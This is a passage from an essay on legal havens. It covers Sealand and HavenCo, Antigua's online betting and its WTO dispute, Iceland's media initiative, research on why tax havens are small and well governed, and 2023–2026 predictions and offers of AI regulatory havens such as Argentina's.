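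In 1965 Roy Bates, a former army major, set up a pirate radio station on a similar fort closer to land. A court fined him £100 because that fort was within three miles of the coast, where British broadcasting law applied. He moved to the outer platform, drove off a rival station's crew with petrol bombs, and on 2 September 1967 declared it the independent Principality of Sealand, with himself as prince. The Ministry of Defence offered him £5,000 to leave, but he asked for £90,000.

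The next year his son Michael fired a pistol across the bow of a ship working on a nearby buoy. An English judge held that the Firearms Act did not apply so far out to sea. Sealand's supporters have treated this judgment as proof of independence. In Grimmelmann's narrower reading, the judge accepted that Parliament could make laws for British subjects on the platform, and found only that it had not done so in this act. Ministers then decided to leave Bates alone, because he was doing no actual harm and the government had no use for the fort.

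Other legal developments went against Sealand. In 1978 a court in Cologne refused to let a German give up his citizenship for Sealand's, holding that a man-made platform was not territory and that the people connected with it did not form a community. In 1987 Britain extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve, which put Sealand inside them. No country recognises Sealand as a state.

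Other havens have also depended on a large state's tolerance, as the Cayman Islands did when Britain let their secrecy laws stand. Sealand's position was weaker because Britain tolerated it only while it was harmless, and HavenCo intended to publish things that other governments wanted to suppress.

### The founders and their reasons for leaving Anguilla

HavenCo's main founders were Sean Hastings, an American programmer, and Ryan Lackey, who had dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They met in 1998 at a conference on Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean, where Hastings had gone to work on online gambling.

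Anguilla already had a small data haven run by another American programmer, Vince Cate. In a later talk, Lackey recalled that it used car batteries for backup power and hosted a database of American driver's licence records. US law limited how long such records could be kept, but the client kept them forever. European officials had feared this kind of business in the 1970s.

Hastings and Lackey decided that Anguilla was unsuitable. Pornography and gambling were illegal there, a court could order a company to close, and Hastings had come to believe the government was corrupt. Lackey recalls that the group had rented a house from an official's brother at an above-market rate, and that their work permits stopped being valid when the other party won an election.

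HavenCo's founders considered building an island on an underwater bank off San Diego. They also considered putting the servers on a barge loaded with toxic waste, so that nobody could attack it without causing an environmental disaster. Then they found Sealand in a book called *How to Start Your Own Country*, and the Bates family liked their proposal.

### What HavenCo promised and what it built

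HavenCo launched in June 2000 with a cover story in *Wired*. It offered to host almost anything, though it banned spam, hacking, child pornography and the laundering of drug money. It expected its typical customer to be a company seeking to protect its records from subpoenas. Its business plan forecast revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year and an eventual stock market value of $500 million.

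The founders also planned for British interference. If Britain cut the cables, HavenCo would switch to satellites, and if it tried a blockade, Sealand would negotiate. In the worst case, HavenCo would accept British law and carry on as an ordinary British hosting company. The founders worried less about their landlords, the Bates family. They thought the family was unlikely to break the contract, because HavenCo would control Sealand once it occupied the platform.

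The company hardly existed in the form reporters described. *HavenCo* (Lackey, 2003), a set of slides for a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, showed that it had very little equipment.

| | Plans and publicity | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| Server rooms | Racks of machines filling a tower leg, in a nitrogen atmosphere that visitors could enter only with scuba gear | Five racks, mostly empty, and no nitrogen |
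| Network | Fast links to several countries, with satellites as a backup | A 128-kilobit satellite link until January 2001, then an 8-megabit connection through Felixstowe |
| Security | Four armed guards on duty at all times | One or two people on board, except when the press visited |
| Server hardware | Tamper-resistant modules | Not installed, for lack of money |

HavenCo's satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection of the time. Its faster replacement ran from a data centre in London to an office building in Felixstowe, and from there by Wi-Fi to the platform. HavenCo, which sold protection from British law, therefore sent most of its traffic through Britain. When Winstar, which supplied the circuit to Felixstowe, went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, Sealand was cut off until HavenCo restored a satellite link about a week later. That link was so slow that many customers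 left. Attacks that flooded the network with traffic also caused outages, some lasting three or four days.

Sealand had to generate its own electricity and bring in fuel, food and equipment by boat. Lackey estimated that hosting a machine there cost about ten times as much as on land.

### Customers, money and the takeover

HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Its cheapest plan cost $750 a month, so ten customers on that plan would have paid $90,000 a year. Hastings and his wife Jo, both founders, left within months of the launch. By summer 2001 HavenCo was roughly covering its cash costs, but only because it had stopped paying salaries. Lackey lived on the platform, ran the technical side and paid security staff from his own accounts. He later said the company owed him $220,000.

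HavenCo failed to pay Sealand the large sums it had agreed to pay on a fixed schedule. At first this caused no trouble, because Michael Bates was running HavenCo and was also Sealand's regent. In autumn 2001 an adviser to the Bates family became involved and argued that HavenCo's customers were harming Sealand's campaign for recognition. Lackey began hiding new services from the family.

Lackey and the Bates family broke over a 2002 proposal by Alex Tan, a Malaysian entrepreneur, to stream legally bought DVDs from Sealand, showing each copy to one customer at a time. A US court had already ruled against a similar music service. The family refused, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand. Lackey asked whether the family really believed in Sealand's legal status if they were so worried about publicity.

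In November 2002 Sealand took over HavenCo under an agreement to issue shares and repay its debts. Lackey says Michael Bates and his advisers broke the agreement and took Lackey's personal servers within five days of his leaving. He concluded that HavenCo had been "effectively 'nationalized'". Bates disputes this account, and says he too put a lot of time and effort into the company and got almost nothing back.

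Lackey made all this public in August 2003. HavenCo's new managers said they would host nothing contrary to "international custom and practice", and by 2007 their terms banned copyright infringement and pornography that was illegal in the EU. In 2008 HavenCo's web address began to point to a server outside Sealand's network, and the website later disappeared.

### Why HavenCo failed

Grimmelmann argues that few businesses needed what HavenCo sold. In an example he takes from *Wired*, an imaginary company called MacroMaxx keeps its email on Sealand so that it can tell a court the messages are not on its premises. But MacroMaxx has offices and managers on land, so as long as it can retrieve the messages, a judge can order it to do so and jail managers who refuse. The whole company would have to move to Sealand to escape the judge, and the concrete platform is too small to hold it.

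People who ignored the law did not need HavenCo either. A criminal could rent a server with a stolen credit card, and ordinary users shared music free on Napster, which had launched the year before. Many of the remaining customers could host their sites legally in another large country. Gambling sites that were illegal in America could run on European servers, and hate speech that was illegal in Europe could be hosted in America. The Tibetan government in exile, HavenCo's only publicly confirmed client, later used a hosting company in Arkansas.

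Grimmelmann mainly argues that a business defying the law still needs law to protect it. HavenCo rejected the internet laws of existing countries, but it wanted international law to protect Sealand from Britain, and Sealand's law to protect HavenCo's property from the Bates family. Sealand had no independent judges, and its constitution gave the prince final authority. A British court could have helped HavenCo only by claiming authority over Sealand, which would have destroyed HavenCo's reason for being there. Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little law, whereas earlier writers had treated its collapse as a victory for national governments.

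The founders relied on Britain in other ways too. In 2001 Sealand's head of security said that the British government would not let a foreign power seize the platform. When the platform caught fire in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter rescued the only man on board.

Lackey's slides support much of this. His first lesson is that political and contract stability is critical, and he didn't sue partly because a court would probably have ruled against Sealand's sovereignty. But the takeover came more than two years after the launch, when HavenCo was already stagnating, and HavenCo had broken its contract first. Lackey mostly describes ordinary business failures in the earlier period. The founders never raised all the money they wanted, and nobody was in charge of sales, so they lost or mishandled nearly all the first inquiries. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part II* (2011) likewise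 calls HavenCo, on one level, a typical dot-com failure, "overhyped and underused".

According to the slides, HavenCo couldn't process payments, so a gambling site that wanted to take bets had to set up a company and a bank account in another country. Once it had done that, it rarely came back to put a server on Sealand. An honest Sealand court would not have solved this problem. HavenCo's creditors lost their money because Sealand had too little law, but the lack of banking better explains why HavenCo had so few customers.

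National governments also had power over what Sealand hosted, even though none raided it, because Roy Bates wanted them to accept Sealand. The United States never acted against the film service because the Bates family turned the service away first. In August 2001, Bates told an interviewer that he would do nothing "anti-British or unethical". This was before the attacks of 11 September, which Hastings has suggested made Sealand cautious.

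### Antigua's online bookmakers

A gambling company that wanted a recognised government, courts and bank accounts could go to Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state that became independent from Britain in 1981. From 1994 it licensed bookmakers and casinos to take bets from abroad by telephone and later online. A bookmaker's licence cost $75,000 a year and a casino's $100,000. By the government's count, 119 licensed operators employed about 3,000 people in 1999, in a country of fewer than 80,000. Antigua was both the operators' legal seat and their host, since their staff and servers were on the island. Most of their customers were in the United States.

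Jay Cohen, a former options trader from San Francisco, helped set up one of these operators, World Sports Exchange, in 1996. American customers each wired at least $300 to an account in Antigua and placed bets by phone or over the internet. In 1998 federal prosecutors in New York charged Cohen and 20 other people connected with offshore betting companies under the Wire Act of 1961, which forbids betting businesses to use telephone lines to take sports bets across state or national borders.

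Cohen returned to the United States to fight the charges, believing that a business licensed in Antigua was legal. A jury convicted him in 2000, and a judge sentenced him to 21 months in prison. The appeals court held that the bets had to be legal in both Antigua and New York, and they were illegal in New York. Antigua had no power to protect him once he was in the United States, and Americans who ran such companies now had to choose between keeping their business and returning home.

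Arrests affected only people who entered the United States, so officials also targeted payments. Card companies give each type of business a code, which lets banks identify and refuse gambling payments. In 2002 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, got Citibank to block such payments, and PayPal agreed to stop handling them for New Yorkers. A 2006 law extended this approach to the whole country. Under the law, gambling businesses committed a crime if they accepted payments for illegal online bets, and regulators had to make banks block those payments. PartyGaming, a company based in Gibraltar and listed in London, stopped taking American customers, and its shares lost more than half their value in a day.

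Prosecutors meanwhile arrested executives who passed through American airports. In July 2006 they detained David Carruthers, the British head of BetOnSports, while he changed planes in Dallas on his way to Costa Rica. He later pleaded guilty and received a 33-month sentence. In 2011 prosecutors charged the founders of three large poker sites that still took American players, and seized the sites' .com addresses, which an American company administers.

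Antigua's industry shrank to 28 operators with fewer than 500 employees by 2003. Its government blamed the American measures, although competition from Costa Rica and from Britain, which had cut its betting tax in 2001, also contributed. Some offshore sites still take bets from Americans, but the blockade took most of the market away from companies that wanted to use ordinary banks.

### Antigua at the World Trade Organization

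Antigua, unlike Sealand, was a recognised state and could bring a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between governments. It brought one against the United States in 2003. Antigua argued that the United States had promised in 1994 to open its market for recreational services to foreign suppliers, and that these services included gambling. The United States replied that it had never meant to include gambling.

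The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in April 2005 that the promise covered gambling. It accepted that a country may restrict online betting to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied its restrictions equally, because an American statute on horse racing appeared to let only domestic companies take remote bets across state lines.

The United States did not change its laws, and in 2007 it announced that it would withdraw its promise on gambling. It negotiated compensation with the EU, Canada and Japan, but not with Antigua. Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, roughly three times the size of its economy, while the United States proposed $500,000. The arbitrators allowed $21 million a year. They assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races, so they counted only Antigua's lost share of that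 much smaller market.

The award allowed Antigua to retaliate against American trade but did not require the United States to pay it. A country that wins a WTO case can normally put tariffs on the loser's goods, but about half of Antigua's imports came from the United States, so tariffs would mainly have raised prices for Antiguans. The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend protection for American copyrights, patents and trademarks up to the value of the award, and the WTO gave final authorisation in January 2013. Antigua discussed a website that would sell American films and software without paying their owners, but did not open one. By 2018 the annual awards added up to more than $200 million, and Antigua had collected nothing.

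Antigua's experience shows the limits of Grimmelmann's explanation of HavenCo. Antigua had courts, a licensing system and recognition under international law, and it attracted more than a hundred companies, while Sealand attracted about ten. But legal recognition couldn't give those companies access to American customers. Until 2014, Britain let companies licensed in Antigua advertise to British gamblers because it had approved Antigua's regulator. Since then, it has required a British licence for any company that takes bets from people in Britain.

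### Iceland's media initiative

In a post for the Social Media Collective, Grimmelmann argued that freedom depends on institutions "resilient enough to stand up to power" and restrained enough not to misuse their own power. Iceland tried to build a haven on such institutions. In August 2009 a court order stopped its public broadcaster from reporting on the leaked loan records of Kaupthing, a failed bank. The newsreader directed viewers to WikiLeaks, which had published the records.

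Birgitta Jónsdóttir, a member of parliament, then worked with people from WikiLeaks and others on the Icelandic Modern Media Initiative. They wanted to combine the best protections they could find in other countries' laws for journalists' sources, whistleblowers, internet companies that carry other people's material, and publishers facing libel suits. A foreign newspaper would be able to publish from Iceland under these laws. Parliament adopted the proposal in June 2010 with no votes against it.

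Iceland's parliament adopted a resolution telling the government to draft laws that would make the country a safe haven. Grimmelmann presents Iceland as having already become one, and points out that it has a police force, public support for the law and a parliament founded in 930. The government was slow to draft the laws. A media act of 2011 protected journalists' sources, and an information act of 2012 widened access to official documents. A whistleblower act followed in 2020, a decade after the resolution, but the promised reform of libel law stalled.

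The libel proposals also faced a legal obstacle because Iceland belongs to the Lugano Convention, under which European countries generally enforce one another's civil judgments. Iceland could not simply ignore a French libel award against a publisher with money in Reykjavík. Even if it did, a newspaper with reporters and readers in Paris would remain within reach of French courts, as MacroMaxx remained within reach of American ones.

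No major foreign news organisation moved to Iceland. The country attracted data centres, but mainly because of its cheap renewable electricity and cool climate. Some small hosting companies advertise Iceland's protection of speech and privacy. Since 2021, the American domain seller Namecheap has used a Reykjavík company to hide its customers' names from the public register of web addresses.

Iceland's courts helped WikiLeaks with payments, a problem that HavenCo never solved. After Visa and Mastercard cut off donations to WikiLeaks, their Icelandic partner, Valitor, closed the account of a company that collected the money. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Valitor to reopen the account or pay a daily fine. This protection covered only companies under the jurisdiction of Icelandic courts. In December 2010 a US court ordered Twitter to hand over Jónsdóttir's account records for an investigation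 of WikiLeaks. She was a sitting member of Iceland's parliament, but Twitter was in California, and a federal judge upheld the order.

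## Why the successful havens were small and well governed

Most tax havens are tiny. Of the 39 studied in *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2006), only eight had more than a million inhabitants. One reason is that a small country gives up less tax at home by becoming a haven, but can earn nearly as much from foreigners as a large one.

Suppose a country can raise $50 million a year from foreign companies by ending its tax on company profits. A small island that used to collect $20 million a year from its own shops and hotels through that tax gains $30 million, while a country that used to collect $2 billion from its own companies loses $1.95 billion.

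*The Market for Tax Havens* (Laffitte, 2024) points out that a tax haven's customers need little there, often only a postbox. By 1994 the British Virgin Islands had registered more than 130,000 international business companies, almost half of the world market. *Tax Havens in a World of Competing Countries* (Wilson, 2014) reproduces figures from 2009 in which the profits of American-controlled companies in the Cayman Islands were more than five times the islands' GDP. A business that needed local workers or customers could not have grown that large.

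A large country might try to avoid the loss by charging foreigners no tax while taxing its own companies as before, which tax officials call ring-fencing. This works badly if residents can set up a foreign company and pose as foreigners. Laffitte finds that havens tax their own economies at lower rates than other countries do, by about 5 percentage points on personal income and 7 on company profits. Still, some large countries manage to ring-fence. After 1998 the OECD identified 47 preferential tax regimes among its own members.

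Some haven services, such as financial secrecy, cost a large country nothing at home. The United States loses no tax revenue when it tells Latin American governments little about their residents' accounts in Miami, so it can compete with the Cayman Islands for those accounts despite its size. The size argument therefore applies mainly to low taxes that a country must also offer its own residents. It also applies to shipping, because an open registry would have threatened the jobs of Norway's many seafarers, whereas Liberia had very few seafarers to protect.

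### The formal version

Slemrod and Wilson (2009) model the argument in *Tax competition with parasitic tax havens*. In their model, ordinary countries compete for investment by cutting taxes on capital. Havens sell firms "concealment services", which reduce the share of income that ordinary countries can tax, and the ordinary countries spend money trying to stop this.

Wilson explains the effect with an equation. An investment must earn a gross return of R = r + T + D, where r is what the capital could earn elsewhere after tax, T is the tax the firm still pays after using havens, and D is the cost of avoiding the rest of the tax. If r is 5 per cent, T is 2 and D is 0.5, the investment must earn 7.5 per cent. If the government then raises its tax until T reaches 3, firms spend more on using havens. This pushes D up to 0.8 and the required return to 8.8 per cent. The required return has risen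 by 1.3 points, more than the 1-point rise in T, so more capital leaves than would have left without havens. Local workers bear much of the cost through lower wages. Governments that foresee this set lower taxes on capital than they otherwise would.

When countries in the model can choose whether to become havens, the smaller ones do. The largest of these havens benefit little, because the tax they forgo nearly cancels their gain. If other countries persuade them to stop, the price of concealment rises and firms buy less of it, so everyone gains, including the remaining havens. Elsayyad and Konrad (2010) are less optimistic. In their model, closing some havens also makes the rest more profitable, but that makes them more reluctant to quit, and a campaign that ends before all the havens close may leave the rich countries worse off.

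Dharmapala and Hines objected in their working paper that selling concealment would require corrupt officials, whereas havens have low measured corruption. The objection is weak because, as Wilson notes, the model does not distinguish legal avoidance from illegal evasion, and a Swiss banker who kept a client's secret was obeying Swiss law.

### Governance

Small size alone does not make a country a haven. Dharmapala counts 75 countries and territories with fewer than a million people, and only 31 of them are havens.

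Dharmapala and Hines (2009) tested whether the quality of government explains the difference. They averaged five World Bank scores for each country: political stability, the rule of law, control of corruption, government effectiveness, and citizens' ability to hold the government to account. They left out a sixth score, for regulation, because it draws partly on survey questions about taxes. The average country scores about zero on this index, and one point is one standard deviation. Tax havens averaged 0.73 and other countries −0.13.

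Havens are also richer than most countries, and rich countries tend to be better governed, so the comparison controlled for factors including income, population, region, United Nations membership, access to the sea, and distance from New York, Rotterdam or Tokyo. For a typical country of under a million people, a one-point improvement in governance, from Brazil's level to Portugal's, raised the estimated chance of being a haven from 26 to 61 per cent. In the working paper, the estimated rise was from 24 to 63 per cent.

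These percentages are imprecise. They come from only 56 small countries and territories, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect just includes zero. The evidence for the link is stronger among all 208 countries and territories with data.

Dharmapala and Hines think good governance matters because it makes a haven's promises credible. A company that moves its profits to a low-tax country has to believe that taxes will stay low and that the government won't seize its property. They tested this using data on American companies' assets in 55 countries. In the better-governed half, a tax rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 6 per cent more American-owned assets. They found no detectable relationship in the other half, so a badly governed country would apparently gain little by cutting its rate.

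Slemrod found that good governance also predicts which countries issue postage stamps designed for foreign collectors. Credibility can hardly be the whole reason, since a collector who buys an Elvis stamp from Burkina Faso doesn't depend on the country's future policy. Slemrod suggests that good governance scores may also reflect a government's ability to carry out projects that benefit its people. Governance did not predict which countries laundered money.

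It is also possible that becoming a haven improves a country's government. To rule this out, the working paper used the origin of each country's legal system, which usually predates modern taxes, to predict its quality of government. But English law may help havens directly, for example by providing the trust, in which case the test doesn't isolate the effect of governance. The published paper says more cautiously that the relationship does not identify the direction of causality. It shows that bureaucratic efficiency in the early 1980s predicts haven status in 2004, but the havens of 2004 were already havens in the early 1980s, so this can't settle which came first.

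The result also depends on what counts as a haven, and Dharmapala says there is no universally accepted definition. The list in the 2009 paper is based on one kept by the US tax authorities, with additions from a guidebook, and leaves out places where American companies paid more than 20 per cent in tax. Using the OECD's list instead gives similar results. But any such list overrepresents havens that succeeded, because a badly governed country that cut its taxes and attracted nobody would probably not appear on it. Good governance may therefore predict which countries succeed as havens better than it predicts which countries try. Some countries may also be havens by accident. Of 19 countries and territories with no corporate income tax between 2004 and 2013, 13 had no personal income tax either, and may have found both taxes too expensive to administer.

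Dharmapala and Hines left out Liberia because civil war had wrecked its government long after it became a haven, so it was unclear which governance score to use. Its very low score at the time made it an extreme outlier.

### Demand, copying and income

A comparison of countries at one date can't show when or why each became a haven. Laffitte therefore used guidebooks that tax lawyers had written for people looking for a haven, checked against other sources, to date 141 legal reforms in 48 havens up to 2000. The reforms covered matters such as bank secrecy, trusts and tax-exempt companies. A country's first such reform marks the date it became a haven.

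The laws did bring in business. Laffitte compared the dates of the laws with leaked records of more than 800,000 offshore companies and trusts. Ten years after a country introduced international business companies, the number of entities there had roughly tripled.

He then asked whether higher taxes abroad create havens. For each country and year, he measured foreign demand as the average direct tax burden in economies within 2,500 kilometres, giving populous neighbours more weight. Distance matters a surprising amount for a business done on paper. In the leaked records, doubling the distance between a customer's country and a haven roughly halves the number of links between them, perhaps because law and accounting firms specialise by region.

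Havens may cause neighbours to change their taxes, so the study used only the part of each country's tax level that could be predicted from how democratic the country was and whether the left or the right governed it. With this method, a one-standard-deviation increase in demand raised a very small country's chance of becoming a haven by 97 per cent. The chance in any given year was already very low, so even doubling it means few new havens. The effect weakened as country size increased and disappeared well below the median size.

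This supports the size argument, though Laffitte measures size by land area and the argument is about the domestic tax base. Hong Kong, for example, has little land but a large economy.

Competition explained better than demand why existing havens kept passing new laws. When British colonies in the Caribbean and the Pacific became independent, many looked for revenue and passed offshore laws. Each additional law within 1,000 kilometres raised the yearly chance that an existing haven would pass another of its own by about 0.6 percentage points, and by 1.2 points in territories that never became independent. Havens often responded by copying other havens' laws, which they could do because nobody can patent a statute. Anguilla and the Bahamas, for example, adopted the British Virgin Islands' 1984 company law almost word for word.

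Becoming a haven seems to have raised incomes. In the 15 havens with usable data, income per person after ten years was about 40 per cent higher than other countries' experience would have predicted. The figure probably overstates the benefit to residents, because GDP includes profits that belong to foreigners, and statistics for very small countries are poor. Still, farmland shrank by about a fifth over 15 years, which suggests that at least some of the change was real. But the sample includes Hong Kong and Singapore, whose growth had many other causes, and leaves out the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands.

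Laffitte's list has a bias similar to the 2009 paper's, since it includes only places that are havens today. It also excludes Delaware, because researchers have mainly treated American states as havens for other Americans.

### Seven conditions

Taken together with the histories of charters, ships, offshore finance and data, these studies suggest seven conditions for a successful haven.

1. The legal seat can be separated from the activity. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, observes that havens compete mainly for businesses' legal residence, while American states compete for employers' physical presence. If customers had to bring their factories, a small haven would soon run out of land and workers.

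2. Other states recognise what the haven sells. Dutch port officials accept a Liberian registration, but no foreign court had to respect a document from Sealand.

3. Little capital is stuck in the haven. An owner who can leave cheaply has less to fear from a change of government, and the haven has more reason to keep its promises.

4. The fees are large for the haven, while the harm falls elsewhere. Financial services licences supplied 33 per cent of the Cayman Islands' tax revenue in 2020. Laffitte finds that when a new haven appears nearby, other countries keep their total tax revenue roughly steady but move the burden from capital to labour, by about 2 per cent of national income after six years. The workers who pay don't vote in the haven.

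5. Buyers trust the haven's courts. A dependent territory can borrow some of this trust, because an investor may be able to appeal to judges in the governing country. Dharmapala and Hines nevertheless found that territories were no more likely to be havens than independent states with similar characteristics.

6. A large state tolerates the business. New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, had no taxes, but France was reluctant to let it become a haven. It never passed the necessary laws and attracted no such trade. Tolerance need not be a plan. The historian Sævold, whose archival work Dharmapala summarises, concludes that Britain dealt with its Caribbean territories through a series of improvised and inconsistent decisions.

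7. A strict rule elsewhere is worth escaping. Laffitte's results on foreign taxes support this. They are partly compatible with the view in *Tax Havens and the Commercialization of State Sovereignty* that the trade grew out of separate national legal systems, since taxes can still help explain where and when countries entered it.

Delaware, Liberia and the Cayman Islands met most of these conditions, Antigua met some, and HavenCo met almost none.

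| Condition | Delaware: company charters | Liberia: ships | Cayman Islands: trusts and funds | Antigua: online betting | HavenCo: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat separate from activity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: customers abroad, but staff and servers on the island | Partly: customers abroad, but servers on the platform |
| Recognition by other states | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: Britain accepted its licences until 2014, but the United States did not | No |
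| Little capital stuck there | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: offices and equipment | No: Sealand took over the business |
| Large fees, harm elsewhere | Yes: more than a quarter of net general revenue | Partly: harm elsewhere, but under 2 per cent of revenue | Yes: about a third of tax revenue | Yes: about 3,000 jobs at the peak | No: HavenCo fell behind on its payments, and Sealand feared the consequences |
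| Trusted courts | Yes, though some controlling shareholders have left | Partly: owners rely on an American-run register | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tolerance by a large state | Yes: Congress | Yes: the United States | Yes: Britain | No: the United States prosecuted operators and blocked payments | Partly: Britain, while Sealand was harmless |
| Strict rule worth escaping | Yes in 1899, less so now | Yes: crew rules and taxes | Yes: taxes | Yes: the American betting ban | Weak: most customers had legal alternatives |

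The scores are judgments, and the five cases can't prove the conditions, which were partly drawn from them. Iceland, which failed to attract foreign publishers, provides a small outside check. It had recognition and trusted courts, but newspapers couldn't separate their legal seat from their reporters and readers, and the Icelandic treasury stood to earn little.

A large state's tolerance can apparently matter more than good local institutions. Liberia's ship register survived civil war with American support, while Antigua's courts couldn't protect its betting industry from American opposition.

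Liberia could also manage without trusted courts because shipowners kept so little there. In the 2006 working paper, countries with flags of convenience had an average governance score of 0.38, compared with 0.73 for tax havens. The difference makes sense if buyers care about local courts only to the extent that they depend on them. A shipowner who loses confidence in Liberia can register the ship elsewhere, but a family that puts its fortune into a Cayman trust may depend on Cayman judges for decades.

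## Predictions and offers of AI havens, 2023 to 2026

Warnings that AI would move offshore began in 2023, when few countries had any rules for it. Some who gave these warnings wanted tougher enforcement, while others wanted governments not to regulate AI. By 2026 Argentina was advertising itself as an AI haven, which is the first practical test of these warnings.

### The comparison with money laundering

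Nussbaum, who worked as an intelligence analyst for New York State before becoming an academic, based his 2023 prediction on similarities between AI and illicit finance. Both cross borders almost instantly and involve assets that are hard to find or seize abroad, and investigators of either need help from several governments. Wherever two countries' laws differ, lawyers and consultants can sell advice on exploiting the difference. His imagined election scheme spreads one service over five jurisdictions, so each government would see only part of it. He also expects American states to undercut one another, as they already do with company charters and trusts.

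He concedes that the most effective systems of 2023 were expensive and mostly belonged to large firms that had much to lose, in court and in reputation, from behaving irresponsibly. His prediction therefore depends on models becoming small and cheap enough for less cautious organisations to run. Models of the quality that impressed people in 2023 now are. But leading systems are still very expensive to build, and the firms that build them still have much to lose. Nussbaum's scheme is more plausible for a small operator with a copied or older model.

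One of his own examples also weakens the case for expecting AI havens. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority objected to ChatGPT, and OpenAI cut off Italian users. OpenAI then gave users more information about their data and more control over it to get its Italian customers back, and it restored the service about a month after the cutoff.

Nussbaum would fight offshore AI much as governments fight money laundering. Large technology companies, like banks, would have to police the use of their services. Investigators from several countries would work together, and whistleblowers and journalists would expose the worst abuses. He doubts this would work very well, because money laundering remains a major problem. The record on tax evasion is more encouraging, since automatic reporting by foreign banks closed most of Denmark's offshore tax gap. A similar reporting duty might work on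 companies that rent out AI chips, if they depend on the large markets as heavily as banks do.

### The merchant fleet and the developers' warnings

Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, a free-market essay from July 2025, also cites the history of shipping, but as a warning against regulation. In the 1950s the United States registered half of the world's shipping capacity, and its share has since fallen to 0.57 per cent. The essay suggests that AI companies might leave in the same way if the federal government required licences for AI products. It argues that governments should compete for developers as McDonald's and Burger King compete for customers.

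The American share of the fleet did fall, but the comparison with AI licensing is loose. American shipyards had built much of the 1950s fleet for the Second World War, so the country's share was bound to shrink as other countries rebuilt their fleets. Owners who later left the American flag did so mainly to avoid the cost of American crews, and they kept their access to American ports. A licence required for every AI product sold in the United States would work more like a port inspection than a rule about flags, because a developer could not escape it by registering in another country.

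Developers have also issued warnings. The closest to a prediction of havens is OpenAI's remark that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive development to places with minimal oversight. OpenAI's best-known threat came in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was then still a draft. Within days he said that it had no plans to leave. Leaving would have meant giving up its European customers rather than moving its research, which was already in the United States.

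In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, partly because it expected the bill to make engineers and entrepreneurs leave the state. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever its head office was. The governor vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested. A year later OpenAI promised California's attorney general that it would stay in the state.

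Much of the industry's lobbying concerns competition from China rather than relocation. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". If that is the danger, regulation could do harm even if no company relocated, because American developers would slow down and lose to rivals already abroad.

### The case against deregulating to win

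Gilad Abiri, a law professor in China, wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation* against this argument. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He rejects the belief's assumptions that a lead gained this way will last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that the country in front will be safer.

He argues that a country that abandoned its safeguards for speed would gain a lead of months at most, citing a measured gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. On innovation, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies, and he draws on research into environmental law, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. On security, he expects deregulation to help propagandists and hackers, later to put biological weapons within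 more people's reach, and eventually to encourage governments to deploy systems they can't control.

Abiri is writing mainly about the United States and China, but his evidence on costs applies to havens too. If complying with safety rules is cheap, few developers will relocate to avoid it. His further claim that investment flows towards regulated markets is too strong. Toma (2026), in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, puts private AI investment in the United States at nearly ten times the EU's, although the EU has the more comprehensive AI law. Many other factors explain that gap, including America's deeper capital markets, but it gives little support to the idea that regulation attracts investment.

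AI's rapid spread weakens the case for deregulating to get ahead, but it also means that a developer in a lenient country may soon be able to offer what stricter countries restrict. Abiri proposes stronger common safeguards, which would require the cooperation that governments competing over AI have so far avoided.

### A game between governments and companies

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold analyse AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies respond to each other. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies can comply or try to evade the rules, for instance by supplying customers from abroad. The government may tolerate the evasion or extend its law to foreign suppliers. A company that still refuses to comply can leave the market, as Google did in China over censorship. Companies are more likely to comply if evasion costs more than compliance, or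 if they expect the government to get tougher.

When several governments regulate AI, they also compete for AI companies and their investment. Companies can then pit one country against another and win weaker rules without moving. Lancieri and colleagues think the French developer Mistral partly managed this in the EU. They also think technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator so thoroughly that it didn't enforce European privacy law against them. A threat to relocate can weaken regulation even if the company never intends to move.

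In the journal version of their argument, Lancieri and colleagues describe a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If countries accept differences in one another's rules, companies can exploit those differences. If each country applies its own rules to every AI product used there, companies gain less by moving, but they may have to build a separate version for each market or abandon some markets. Common rules would avoid both problems, and competition authorities have partly achieved them for company mergers. Lancieri and colleagues expect rivalry between governments to prevent common rules for AI in most areas.

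They also point to the United States as a destination for regulatory arbitrage. In January 2025 President Trump issued an order rescinding several of the previous administration's safety and transparency requirements, which they think might encourage companies to shift operations there. This complicates predictions about small havens, because a developer that disliked European rules could move to a country that already had most of the leading companies, along with their engineers, investors and customers. A small haven would appeal mainly to developers who wanted to leave the United States, where a growing number of states have since passed AI laws.

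### Argentina's offer

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has made the most explicit offer. "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence," he told the US Chamber of Commerce in Washington in October 2026, according to ABC News' *Argentina’s Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026). He has also proposed a new kind of company run entirely by AI agents. His main aim is to attract data centres, which many Americans and Europeans no longer want near their homes.

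Most of these would go to Patagonia, the cold and thinly populated south of the country. Its strong winds could generate electricity, and Vaca Muerta, one of the world's largest shale deposits, could fuel power stations. In the terms used earlier, Argentina wants to be a host and has shown less interest in becoming a developer's legal seat.

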